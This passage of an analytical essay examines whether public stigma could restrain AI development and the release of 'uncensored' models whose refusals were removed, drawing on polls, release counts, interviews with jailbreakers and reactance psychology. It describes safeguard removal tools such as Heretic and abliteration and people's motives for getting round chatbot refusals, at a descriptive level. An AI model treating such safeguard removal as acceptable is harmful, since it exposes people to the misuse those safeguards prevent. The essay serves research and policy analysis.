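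Politicians may have a similar problem. Soares of MIRI reported that most of the elected officials his organisation approached would not comment publicly on its warnings. Some praised them in private, though possibly only out of politeness. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tries to solve the problem by publicising the majority in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In its polls, voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The group has reason to choose favourable questions, but Quinnipiac's 86% suggests that the wording does not explain the whole result.

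Since then, national news organisations have paid for similar polls and put the results in their headlines. If not knowing how large the majority is were the main obstacle to stigma, that obstacle should now be shrinking, and Miller's explanation would predict more open condemnation than in 2025.

### Restraint without persuasion

Miller's essay says disapproval could stop AI development by acting on talent, funding, suppliers and the law. Through each of these, stigma can restrain even someone who doesn't care about it. A developer who is proud of being denounced will still publish less, or reach fewer people, if his host deletes his page, a payment firm closes his donation account or a collaborator drops out to protect her own career.

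The gatekeepers don't have to agree with the condemnation either. A payment firm with no opinion about AI will drop a customer if it expects complaints about him to cost more than he pays in fees. Its decision depends on how it expects its other customers, its bank and its regulators to react. Common knowledge therefore matters for gatekeepers, because a firm that thinks hardly anyone objects to uncensored models has no commercial reason to act, even if most of its customers do object.

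On this view, condemnation is worthwhile even if a fringe applauds the people condemned. Miller conceded that radical activists might keep trying to build AI under a taboo, but he did not expect them to get far without large institutions behind them. Admirers on a forum can't supply the data centres they would need. Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan regardless of what Kilcher's fans thought, and social media companies have removed extremist groups despite their followers' anger.

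Miller thought that AI researchers would be especially sensitive to stigma because they were used to high pay and admiration, and could take their skills to video games or cybersecurity instead. He contrasted them with scientists in controversial fields, who were thick-skinned because more sensitive people had left or never joined. That contrast suggests a limit to his strategy, since the longer a stigma lasts, the larger the share of remaining researchers who aren't bothered by it. One critic of his essay feared that AI would end up in the hands of people who are content to work in secret.

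How much this matters depends on what those people can do without help. Training a large model from scratch takes investors, thousands of specialised chips and many skilled employees, so a few enthusiasts who don't mind condemnation can't do it on their own. But one skilled person can modify a model that a company has already published, using a downloaded copy and some rented computing, and may need a host only to distribute the result.

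### Research fields that became disreputable

A reader of the essay asked Miller whether social stigma had ever slowed a technology. He replied with examples from science, saying that left-wing critics had greatly slowed the growth of behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology, and research on intelligence and sex differences by stigmatising them. Students stayed away, governments withheld grants and leading journals rejected the work. Activists could use the same methods against AI.

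The example is relevant because it involves the gatekeepers of a research career rather than researchers' feelings. Miller works in evolutionary psychology, so he has seen the effects first-hand, but he also has a personal interest in the claim that critics held his field back. He gave no figures. Testing the claim would require comparing grants, doctoral students and publications in these fields with those in similar fields that escaped the stigma, while allowing for the possibility that some grant applications failed because reviewers thought the science was poor.

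The later history of behaviour genetics suggests that stigma restrains researchers less when their work becomes cheap. The cost of reading DNA fell, large collections of genetic data became available, and in 2018 James Lee and colleagues published a genetic study of schooling covering 1.1 million people. The field may still be smaller than it would have been without its critics, but stigma did not prevent a large increase in what its researchers could do.

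A second critic pointed out another difference between AI and these fields. Behaviour genetics is a small academic specialism with little money at stake, so a hostile committee can do it serious harm, whereas AI companies have customers. The reader who asked for examples had suggested nuclear power and risky virus research, but added that both need controlled materials or special laboratories, while people can do a good deal of AI research in private. These cases support a modest version of Miller's claim, that stigma slows work which depends on a few institutions able to refuse it. They are poor evidence that stigma would slow someone who needs only a computer and a published model.

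### Pornography and the power of money

The best counterexample in the discussion came from a reader who pointed out that pornography thrives despite a weak stigma because it is profitable. If AI becomes more profitable than pornography, a weak stigma should restrain it even less.

Miller, who had taught courses on human sexuality for 20 years, answered that a pornography producer needs only a couple of performers, a small crew and a few thousand dollars of equipment. An AI company needs tens of millions of dollars, skilled developers and cloud computing, all of which other people can refuse to supply. Another reader brought up cybercrime, which carries more stigma than pornography and needs more skill, but flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate it.

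Miller's answer is convincing for companies that train large models. But it also implies that most of the objection holds for uncensored models, whose makers have more in common with the small producers of pornography than with OpenAI. There are many of these makers, their costs are low, and each can carry on when another stops.

But small producers still use large distributors, and condemnation has changed how one distributor behaves. In December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote about videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, a site to which anyone could then upload. Within days Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there, and the site removed all videos from unverified users, which were most of its collection. Pornography as a whole carried on, but the condemnation worked against a specific practice that hardly anyone would defend, and did so through two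 payment firms. A campaign to stop sites from hosting models advertised for fraud would resemble this one more closely than a campaign against uncensored models in general would, since some people want those for fiction or security research.

### Party politics and the reach of a taboo

Stigma might also tie AI safety to one political party, and members of the other party could then start to admire whatever AI safety's supporters condemn. Miller himself has given some grounds for this worry. At a 2025 conference of national conservatives, he called AI developers "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". A sympathetic reader of a related talk asked what would stop liberals from deciding to support AI if conservatives hated it as a liberal project.

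Miller replied that he was fitting the message to the audience. He had told conservatives how AI could undermine the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage because they care about both, and he would talk to liberals about economic inequality. The reader agreed with that strategy but thought it did not require insulting liberals. A speaker could tell conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots were doing to relationships. The reader's argument seems better, because a recorded speech reaches people outside the room, so a message meant for one side has to be at least tolerable to the other.

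Polls do not yet show the parties on opposite sides. In the AP-NORC results that Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a large gap but a majority of both. The AI Policy Institute calls the partisan differences in its own polling negligible. But a split could grow over jobs or American leadership in AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. A Republican politician could use that figure to argue that condemning American developers helps China, though this argument would be harder to use in defence of an altered Chinese model.

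Other critics doubted that any stigma could become broad enough to matter. One argued that it would have to be about as universal as the taboo on incest, so that a developer could hardly find anyone willing to talk to him. Cryptocurrency and gene editing have both provoked outrage, and large communities still work on them. Miller said that how strong the stigma must be is an empirical question, and that much less would frighten off investors and young recruits. This is plausible for a publicly traded company, whose investors can easily buy something else, but less plausible for a hobbyist with neither investors nor recruits.

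The critic who had rejected the comparison with behaviour genetics also thought AI was too broad a category to stigmatise. Most uses of AI are harmless, the critic argued, and respectable companies would join in condemning the worst ones, so the blame would fall on particular developers rather than on AI as a whole. This objection counts against Miller's plan but helps anyone who only wants to discourage reckless releases. They need the public to accept a distinction between careful and careless publication, but not to disapprove of AI itself.

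### When one release is enough

A narrow stigma could succeed with most developers and still fail to prevent the harm, since anyone can copy a model once a single person has published it. Suppose *n* developers each have a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous model, and their decisions are independent. The probability that nobody releases one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one release is

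1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 100 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing, the probability of at least one release is 99.4%. If stigma halves each developer's chance to 2.5%, that probability falls only to 92.0%. With five firms that each have a 20% chance, halving each firm's chance to 10% lowers the probability of at least one release from 67.2% to 41.0%. To reach 41.0% with 100 developers, stigma would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.5%, a reduction of roughly nine-tenths.

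The difference is even clearer when one group depends on the other. Makers of uncensored models can't alter the base model a firm has trained until the firm publishes its weights. Suppose the five firms are deciding whether to publish a model with a dangerous new ability, and that if any of them does, each of the 100 makers has a 5% chance of releasing a version without safeguards.

| Effect of stigma | At least one firm publishes | At least one maker then releases an altered version | Both happen |
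|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 99.4% | 66.8% |
| Halves each maker's chance | 67.2% | 92.0% | 61.9% |
| Halves each firm's chance | 41.0% | 99.4% | 40.7% |

The same proportional change in behaviour therefore prevents about five times as much risk among the firms. This applies only to future models, because the makers can keep altering models the firms have already published.

The calculation treats a hundred releases as no worse than one, so in some cases it understates the benefit of stigma. Halving each maker's chance of releasing an altered version also halves the expected number of versions, from 5 to 2.5. If the later versions would have been more capable or easier to use, preventing them reduces harm even though the first one exists. Stigma can also delay the first version. If 5% is each maker's chance of releasing one within a year, the first appears after about two and a half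 months on average, and halving the chance delays it to about five. Defenders could use that time to fix the weaknesses in their software that the model would help attackers find.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one host's decision affects every maker who relies on it. Suppose condemnation has a 50% chance of persuading the only available host to ban altered models, and that a ban stops everyone. Each maker's overall chance of releasing is again 2.5%, but the probability of at least one release falls from 92.0% to 49.7%. In practice, a ban would stop fewer people, because they could use other hosts or share files directly. Even so, condemnation could achieve more by changing one host's rules than by making a hundred makers slightly ashamed.

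Stigma is therefore more useful against the few firms that train base models than against the many people who modify them. The firms have investors, employees and customers who can withdraw, and each firm that holds back noticeably reduces the total risk. But the firms are harder to accuse, because publishing weights has respectable defenders and a critic has to show that a particular release was careless. Most of the capable open-weight models are also Chinese, so the American public's worries affect their developers only indirectly, through foreign customers and business partners.

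## The view that uncensored releases follow demand, not condemnation

A third view is that condemnation seldom affects a developer's decision to publish, although the arguments about prestige and stigma both assume it does. People make and download uncensored models because they want software that does what they ask, and they would do so whether or not critics objected. In terms of the payoffs used earlier, few developers have a total close enough to zero for condemnation to change their decision. A developer who gets 10 units of use and enjoyment from a model, and loses 1 to the trouble of publishing it, starts at 9. Being denounced would raise his total to 11.2 if he had the forum regular's priorities and lower it to 5.8 if he had the academic's, so he would publish in either case.

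### Ownership, choice and power

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, published several uncensored models in 2023. Many people asked how he had made them, and he answered that May in *Uncensored Models*, an essay that also defends making them.

Hartford's bluntest reason is that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as a toaster, a car or a knife does for its owner. When he asks it a question, he wrote, "I do not want it arguing with me." He also thinks no single set of values suits everyone, and wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group deserve their own models. Developers of open models had often trained them on ChatGPT's answers, so the models picked up its refusals and what Hartford saw as a progressive American outlook.

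Hartford listed legitimate uses that a cautious model hinders, such as writing novels whose characters commit murder, erotic role-play for adults, and learning how a bomb works out of curiosity rather than to build one. He also argued, on more technical grounds, that anyone who wants to give a model their own values has to start from one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

In the essay, he accepts that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. Later in 2023, he said "I do not oppose alignment" in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, but he wanted whoever runs a service to choose its alignment, so that a Catholic charity and the abortion provider Planned Parenthood could each have a model that suits them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had paid for the computing behind Dolphin, one of his model families, as a grant rather than an investment.

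Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, makes a more political case. Heretic's home page has the slogan "Take control of the most important technology of our time". In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, he objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and says this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He regards models as tools, which implies that criminals will use some of them. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

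Neither man says he wants to be admired for defying anyone, but people who want that rarely say so. Hartford came closest when he ended a list of reasons for uncensored models with "sexy stories and the lulz" ("lulz" is internet slang for amusement, often at someone else's expense). One reader commented that the talk of justice was a cover for wanting erotic role-play. Even if that were true, it would show demand for the product rather than a desire for prestige.

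### Which restriction the makers resent

Hartford and Weidmann both complain about lost freedom, as reactance theory would predict. But the threat they describe comes from companies that train models to refuse, and critics of uncensored releases contribute little to it. If Hartford wants an uncensored model because an ordinary one argues with him, he will still want it after the critics stop condemning such releases. Companies could weaken that motive by training models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

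People who felt no reactance would also make these complaints. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a murder scene has lost something useful and will say so. Reactance would mean that the refusal made her want the scene more than before, and an essay she wrote afterwards can't show that.

There are a few signs that developers reacted to the critics themselves. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford said he had asked a chatbot for counter-arguments because it was more likely to be civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". The attacks on him in 2023 plainly annoyed him, but that is not evidence that they led him to make more models. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms took down the altered models. That could be defiance, or ordinary caution from someone who wants people to be able to use his software.

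### Ordinary users who want a yes

The demand extends beyond people who know how to alter a model. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231, or just over a quarter, had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. They could choose more than one reason, and about equal numbers chose testing the chatbot's limits (129), entertainment (121) and wanting specific information (120).

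Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, much like Hartford's novelist, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Neither mentioned impressing anyone or protesting, but the survey didn't list status or protest as reasons, so it may have missed people who would have chosen them. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" describes most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking" does.

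The survey also suggests that demand for obedience is limited, because 58% of respondents had never had a chatbot refuse them anything. People who do get refused tend to dislike it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated flat refusals far below full compliance, and their views of what a chatbot should do depended much more on how it had responded than on the user's intent. Most such people will never look for an uncensored model, but people who have probably never heard of the dispute over reckless releases still dislike refusals.

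### What early jailbreakers enjoyed

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, asked people about their motives in much more depth. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who deliberately got language models to misbehave. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve people approached who weren't men agreed to take part.

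Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing an existing one. They asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate, recorded about 27 hours of video, labelled more than 2,000 passages, and sorted the labels into categories. They stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer changed the categories much. The method is good for finding which motives exist, but it can't show how common each is in the wider population.

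Most participants did it mainly for its own sake and in their own time. Some described curiosity so absorbing that they lost an hour or two to it. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others were worried about misinformation, automated hacking or insecure products, and wanted to expose the weaknesses before anyone built on them. A few had professional reasons, such as hoping to be hired to do it.

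When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many participants (between 7 and 13, as the researchers use the word) also mentioned credit for contributing something valuable or attention on social media. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. This is prestige, but it came from being funny or clever and didn't depend on anyone condemning the joke. Participants were also careful to credit other people's ideas, so the group seems to have valued originality.

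Inie and colleagues did not name protest as a motive. The closest case was a participant who didn't want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to believe that he had AI under control. That participant was protesting against recklessness, which is closer to the condemners' position than to the accelerationists'. The researchers' first set of labels included "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but they kept both in a leftover group and did not include them in their explanation.

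Only one participant reported any negative feedback, a single comment that publicising jailbreaks was making them fashionable. So people were already jailbreaking models, and enjoying the attention, when almost nobody was condemning them for it. This is good evidence that jailbreaking doesn't need condemnation to get started, but much weaker evidence about how the same people would have reacted to a public campaign against them.

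These motives may not apply directly to makers of uncensored models. One participant defined the activity as getting a model to do what its creators did not want, and another called it a game. People who enjoy getting round refusals need a model that refuses, but Hartford and Weidmann want to remove the refusals. The study also covered people who shared their results openly, and the researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

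### How many uncensored models exist

Several groups have counted uncensored models, and their totals differ by a factor of more than three. The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and looked through everything published by 15 prolific makers, which produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

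The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Another 8,164 entries were compressed copies, which other people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. There were also 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 uncensored models up to September 2025. That is more than twice as many as 10a Labs found in a period that ended six months earlier, mainly because Sokhansanj counted compressed copies as well as originals. The search terms also included "roleplay", which could bring in models that people had adapted for fiction without intending to remove safeguards. To check whether uncensored models behave as advertised, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of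 them. They complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for a group of unmodified models.

The largest count of uncensored models, 11,598, comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Searching by name misses many models because their descriptions are incomplete, so Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models and their training data descended from one another. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and trained a system to use these relationships to identify others. They tested 84 of the models it identified and found that all were uncensored, which makes an error rate above about 3.5% unlikely.

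Their definition is much broader, though. It covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any, such as an early base model from the French company Mistral with over 19 million downloads. Nobody defied a norm by stripping that model, since it had no safeguards to remove. The total is almost the same as 10a Labs' combined count of originals and compressed copies (11,635), but the two figures measure different things.

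NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is one way of removing a model's ability to refuse, so the figure leaves out models altered by other methods. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, which covers models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic.

| Source | Period | Total | What the total includes |
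|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models with one label |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies, found with a wide set of search terms |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies, blends and models that never had safeguards |

These totals come from different methods, so the fall in the number of uncensored models since 2025 that appears when they are put in date order may not be real. Only a series that uses one method throughout, such as 10a Labs' monthly figures, can show growth.

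All the totals are also small compared with the rest of Hugging Face, which held more than 2 million models in September 2025. The 8,608 models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million recorded downloads together, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users must be lower.

### Output rises when the work gets easier

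In the 22 months before Heretic appeared in November 2025, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month, according to 10a Labs. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, or about 1,520 in total. At the earlier rate, they would have published about 400.

The timing strongly suggests that Heretic caused the rise in releases. Nobody published a model made with the tool in October. In November there were 132, or 55.5% of the month's output. The other 106 or so were slightly above the earlier monthly average, so Heretic seems to have added to the older methods without replacing them. The number of makers also rose, from about 640 to more than 1,055. An average of about 29 new makers appeared each month before the tool and about 92 after it.

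Removing a model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of how it worked inside, but with Heretic it required almost none. If makers mainly want to be admired for their skill, it is hard to explain why they release models made this way, because a model that anyone can produce in a few minutes shows very little skill. A desire to show loyalty through sacrifice doesn't explain these releases much better, since they also take less time and effort.

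A status-seeker might still use the tool. Suppose publishing an uncensored model used to bring him 5 units of esteem and take 6 units of effort, so he didn't bother. If the tool reduces the esteem to 2 and the effort to 1, he now publishes. People do more of something when it gets easier, whatever their reasons, so the jump in output is evidence against status as the main motive but doesn't rule it out.

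The applications that people build on uncensored models are more informative. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic increased the supply of models. This acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, which makes it easy to install and run a model on one's own computer. Ollama appears in the documentation for 43% of the applications, while direct downloading from Hugging Face appears in 14%.

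Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to how easy they are to get through Ollama. Many of these developers took a model that was easy to install, whereas developers who wanted to shock people would presumably look for the most notorious one. Few of them got much recognition either. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it publicly and show approval. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly 7 each, and the 92 applications for sexual role-play and stories averaged fewer than 4. Their developers may have hoped for more, but the prospect of such modest recognition is a poor explanation for so much work.

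Makers also seem to alter whatever good models are available. Sokhansanj found that the number of uncensored models tended to jump after companies released major new open-weight models, and that growth slowed in 2025 when fewer notable ones came out. This finding rests on comparing dates on a chart, so it is suggestive at best. 10a Labs found that the Chinese share of newly altered models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and attributed this to Chinese models becoming widely available rather than to makers preferring them.

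### Making a model is not the same as publishing it

Demand explains why someone would download an uncensored model or alter one for their own use. Almost nobody sees a private download, so it can't earn the user prestige. But demand doesn't fully explain why someone would publish a model they altered, since the model works just as well on their own computer.

Habit and generosity might be enough to explain why people publish uncensored models. Programmers who work with free software often share what they make, and uploading a finished model takes little extra effort. 10a Labs found that 61% of makers had published only one uncensored model. This looks more like sharing something they had made for themselves than building a reputation, although some may have hoped for attention and given up when they didn't get it. All the counts leave out people who altered a model and kept it private, who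 are the least likely to care about an audience.

At the other extreme, 22 accounts published 31% of the originals, or about 49 models each. Nobody needs 49 uncensored models for personal use, so these makers must get something else out of it, plausibly standing. The account with the most distinct following published 192 originals, from which other people made about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine per model against an average of 2.4. Copying is a reasonable sign of reputation among people who know the work. But they might copy the models because they are reliable, not because they admire the account's defiance, and the account could have the same reputation even if nobody had condemned it.

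The people who make the compressed copies are mostly a separate group, and some of them are clearly responding to requests. Users have started about 3,000 discussions on the busiest account's public page, many of them asking for particular models. The owner of another large account has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and uncensored models are only 6% of what the account publishes. It adds to the supply of uncensored models without any sign that its owner wants to defy anybody.

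None of these studies recorded when critics condemned a model, how harshly, or whether its maker knew. In April 2026, for example, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models, and one member called it frightening. NPR's count from the following month doesn't include separate figures for before and after the demonstration, so it can't show whether more or fewer people published models as a result. A rise caused by the publicity and a fall caused by shame could have cancelled each other out.

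The data could also leave out a good deal of restraint. 10a Labs dated models by publication date, but could find only those still online when it searched. A maker who took his models down after being criticised would not appear in its figures. Growth might also look steeper than it was, since older models have had more time to disappear.

### The services that make it easy

Even if most makers ignore their critics, condemnation might still work by influencing the few companies and volunteers who make uncensored models convenient to use, if growth depends on that convenience. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj recorded, and twenty served 85.8%. Most of this activity took place on Hugging Face.

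When a service doesn't offer uncensored models, few people may bother to find them elsewhere. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a company that lets customers use models on other people's computers. That could be because providers worry about their reputations, or because people who want an uncensored model prefer to run it in private.

Removing a single maker's page would achieve little, since other accounts usually have copies. One of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but versions of its models still circulate. 10a Labs thinks acting against the copying accounts would affect availability more than acting against the original makers. But copying is largely automated, so new accounts could replace the old ones. The effect would depend on how many users followed the copying accounts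 to a less convenient site. Applications multiplied once installation became simple, which suggests that many users would not.

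## Do people do more of what they are told not to do?

Makers of uncensored models rarely say that criticism motivates them, but it could still push some undecided developers into publishing. The most likely cause of this effect is reactance, which psychologists have studied for sixty years, mostly with messages about drinking, smoking and films. Their experiments show fairly consistently that forceful messages annoy people, but there is much less evidence that annoyed people then do more of what they were told not to do.

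### From a threatened freedom to an act of defiance

Jack Brehm set out the theory of psychological reactance in 1966, and *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes how it works. A freedom is something a person knows about and believes they can do. Anything that makes it harder to exercise is a threat, which can include friendly advice. The threat makes the person angry and leads them to think of arguments against the message. They then try to get the freedom back.

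Critics can threaten a person's freedom to do something only if that person thinks they have it. A student who has never heard of removing a model's safeguards has nothing to defend when critics condemn the practice. But someone who has published a dozen altered models, under licences that permit it, has a freedom they use regularly.

People can restore a freedom directly by exercising it, as when someone drinks after seeing an advertisement against drinking. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect. According to the theory, people can also restore a freedom indirectly. The viewer might decide that he likes alcohol more than he thought, insult the people who made the advertisement, deny that binge-drinking is a problem, spend time with people who drink, or smoke a cigarette instead. A developer could mock his critics or praise somebody else's release, and feel free again without publishing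 anything. Hartford's complaint about "shrill demagoguery" might be an example.

The theory was hard to test because it allowed so many outcomes. Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers inferred it from what people did, and many used it to explain any message that failed. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed a measure. Participants read a message, rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and write down what they were thinking. Assistants then count the thoughts that oppose the message. In experiments on flossing and student drinking, anger and opposing thoughts contributed about equally to reactance, and Dillard and Shen could not separate their effects. Other researchers now also ask participants whether the message tried to make a decision for them, because bad grammar or an ugly font can also annoy people.

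Reactance is stronger when the threatened freedom matters more to the person and when the message is explicit, with phrases such as "you must" or "stop the denial". Some people are also more prone to it by temperament. They dislike rules, want autonomy, care little about social norms, and are more likely to smoke. Such people may be unusually common among makers of uncensored models, in which case those makers would react more strongly than the average participant in psychology experiments.

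People's politics can also affect how threatening they find a message. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 240 and 259 people, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every pro-environmental message, whatever image came with it. An accelerationist might similarly feel threatened by anything an AI safety organisation publishes, however politely it is written.

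### How much forceful wording matters

Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 146 results from 33 studies. Language that threatened people's freedom produced more reactance than milder wording, with a correlation of *r* = .20 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The wording therefore accounts for 4% (*r* squared) of the differences in reactance between people.

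With *r* = .20, a randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of a mild one about 61 times in 100, assuming groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve. If wording made no difference, this would happen 50 times in 100. So forceful wording does increase reactance, but many people who read the mild message still show more reactance than many who read the forceful one.

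According to Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a summary of the research, people reacted more strongly when a message was text alone rather than a format such as video, and when it was about something they did habitually. Both conditions are common in disputes over AI releases, since critics mostly write posts and open letters, and some makers publish dozens of models. The reaction was almost the same whether a message stressed the benefits of complying or the disadvantages of not complying (*r* = −.02).

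Li and Shi found that angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −.23), and so were people with more opposing thoughts (*r* = −.18). Forceful wording raised anger by .21, so if wording affected persuasion only through anger, its effect on persuasion would be about .21 × −.23, or −.05. The reader of the mild message would be the more persuaded one in about 53 of every 100 of the random pairs. The same calculation for opposing thoughts gives −.03. Adding the two results would count some of the effect twice, because anger and opposing thoughts overlap.

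Even −.05 may be too large, because the experimenters controlled which message people read but not who got angry. Someone who already dislikes being told to drink less will probably resent the message and reject it, but the resentment may not cause the rejection.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Both analyses probably include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is not fully independent. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and weaker persuasion was consistent across the studies but relatively weak. Adding more threatening phrases to a message did not reliably increase reactance. Effect sizes also varied widely between studies, and reactance may have reduced persuasion more among men than among women.

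### Annoyance is not defiance

Hong Kong Baptist University's summary also says that forceful language drives audiences "to do the exact opposite" of what a message asks. Li and Shi's figures show only that forceful messages make people angrier than mild ones do, and that angrier people are less persuaded. People who are angry and less persuaded can still move in the intended direction.

Suppose a group of students would have 10 drinks each next week if nobody said anything. A mild leaflet reduces that to 7 and a forceful one reduces it to 8. The forceful leaflet annoyed the students and persuaded them less, but it still reduced their drinking. It would have backfired only if they drank more than 10. To detect that, an experiment needs a third group that gets no leaflet, not just a comparison of forceful and mild wording. People who argue that condemning AI releases backfires are comparing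 condemnation with silence, so their evidence also needs a group that hears no condemnation.

Researchers who compared a warning with no warning have often found that the warning both annoys people and restrains them. In *Impact of health warning labels on snack selection*, every warning label on food caused more reactance than no label, and labels with pictures caused the most. In two other experiments, reported in *Effect of health warning labels on motivation towards energy-dense snack foods*, such labels reduced people's desire for snacks. *Indonesian Adolescents' Perceptions of Front-of-Package Labels on Packaged Food and Drinks* summarises tobacco research suggesting that reactance has only a small effect on what smokers do and may even accompany a stronger intention to quit. One possible reason is that a warning irritates only the smokers who pay attention to it.

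Messages meant to discourage a behaviour do sometimes increase it. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* describes a hospital where a health label attributed to a highly credible source increased sales, but only at the emergency department's machine and only in card payments. The researchers considered reactance as one of three explanations, and pointed out that patients there may have been waiting for hours and already been annoyed with the health service. Because the increase was limited to one machine and one payment method, it could also be due to chance.

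### Warnings that made films more tempting

In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments testing whether warning labels make violent television films a "tainted fruit" that people avoid or a "forbidden fruit" that people want. According to Wren's summary in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, the labels increased interest in the films, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The increase was particularly strong among people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they tended to defy instructions.

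The third experiment is the most useful because it separated information from instruction. Some people like violent films, so a label can attract them just by identifying a film as violent. Bushman and Stack therefore compared a label that only stated that the film contained violence with one that added "viewer discretion is advised". The second label increased interest more. Both gave the same information about the film, so the extra interest probably came from the advice.

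However, the participants were college students who read one-paragraph descriptions of invented films and said how much they wanted to watch them. They did not have to watch anything. The labels were in capital letters with asterisks around them. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that such conspicuous warnings and thin descriptions had produced the effect. They showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs and games, randomly adding or leaving out the ordinary age and content symbols. The symbols did not make the products more attractive to children aged 9 to 11 or to those aged 13 to 15.

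An earlier experiment with real album covers, which Gosselt and colleagues also describe, found that a label warning of explicit lyrics made albums less attractive. But another, by Simmons in 1992, tested something closer to public condemnation than any of the film studies did. Simmons gave 65 college students a list of nine rock albums and told some of them that one was the only album declared legally obscene in Great Britain. Those students ranked that album higher than the other students did. The students knew little about the albums apart from their titles, so "obscene" may have been the most interesting information they had. People who download a model usually have other information, such as its size, its test results and other users' comments.

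Age and sex may matter too. A review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, also summarised by Gosselt and colleagues, found that the appeal of restricted media rose from about age 8 to about 22 and then fell. The average effect was .25 among males and almost zero (.003) among females. Nearly all the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were men. If makers of uncensored models are mostly young men, the average for the whole population would understate their reaction, though the findings may not carry over to publishing software, which takes much more commitment than wanting to watch a film.

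Warnings have a weaker effect on what people choose to look at. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland et al., 2023) reviewed experiments on notices that material may be distressing. Across five studies, people viewed the material at about the same rate with or without a warning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The meta-analysis did find signs that warnings increased viewing in particular circumstances.

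### The anti-drug campaign

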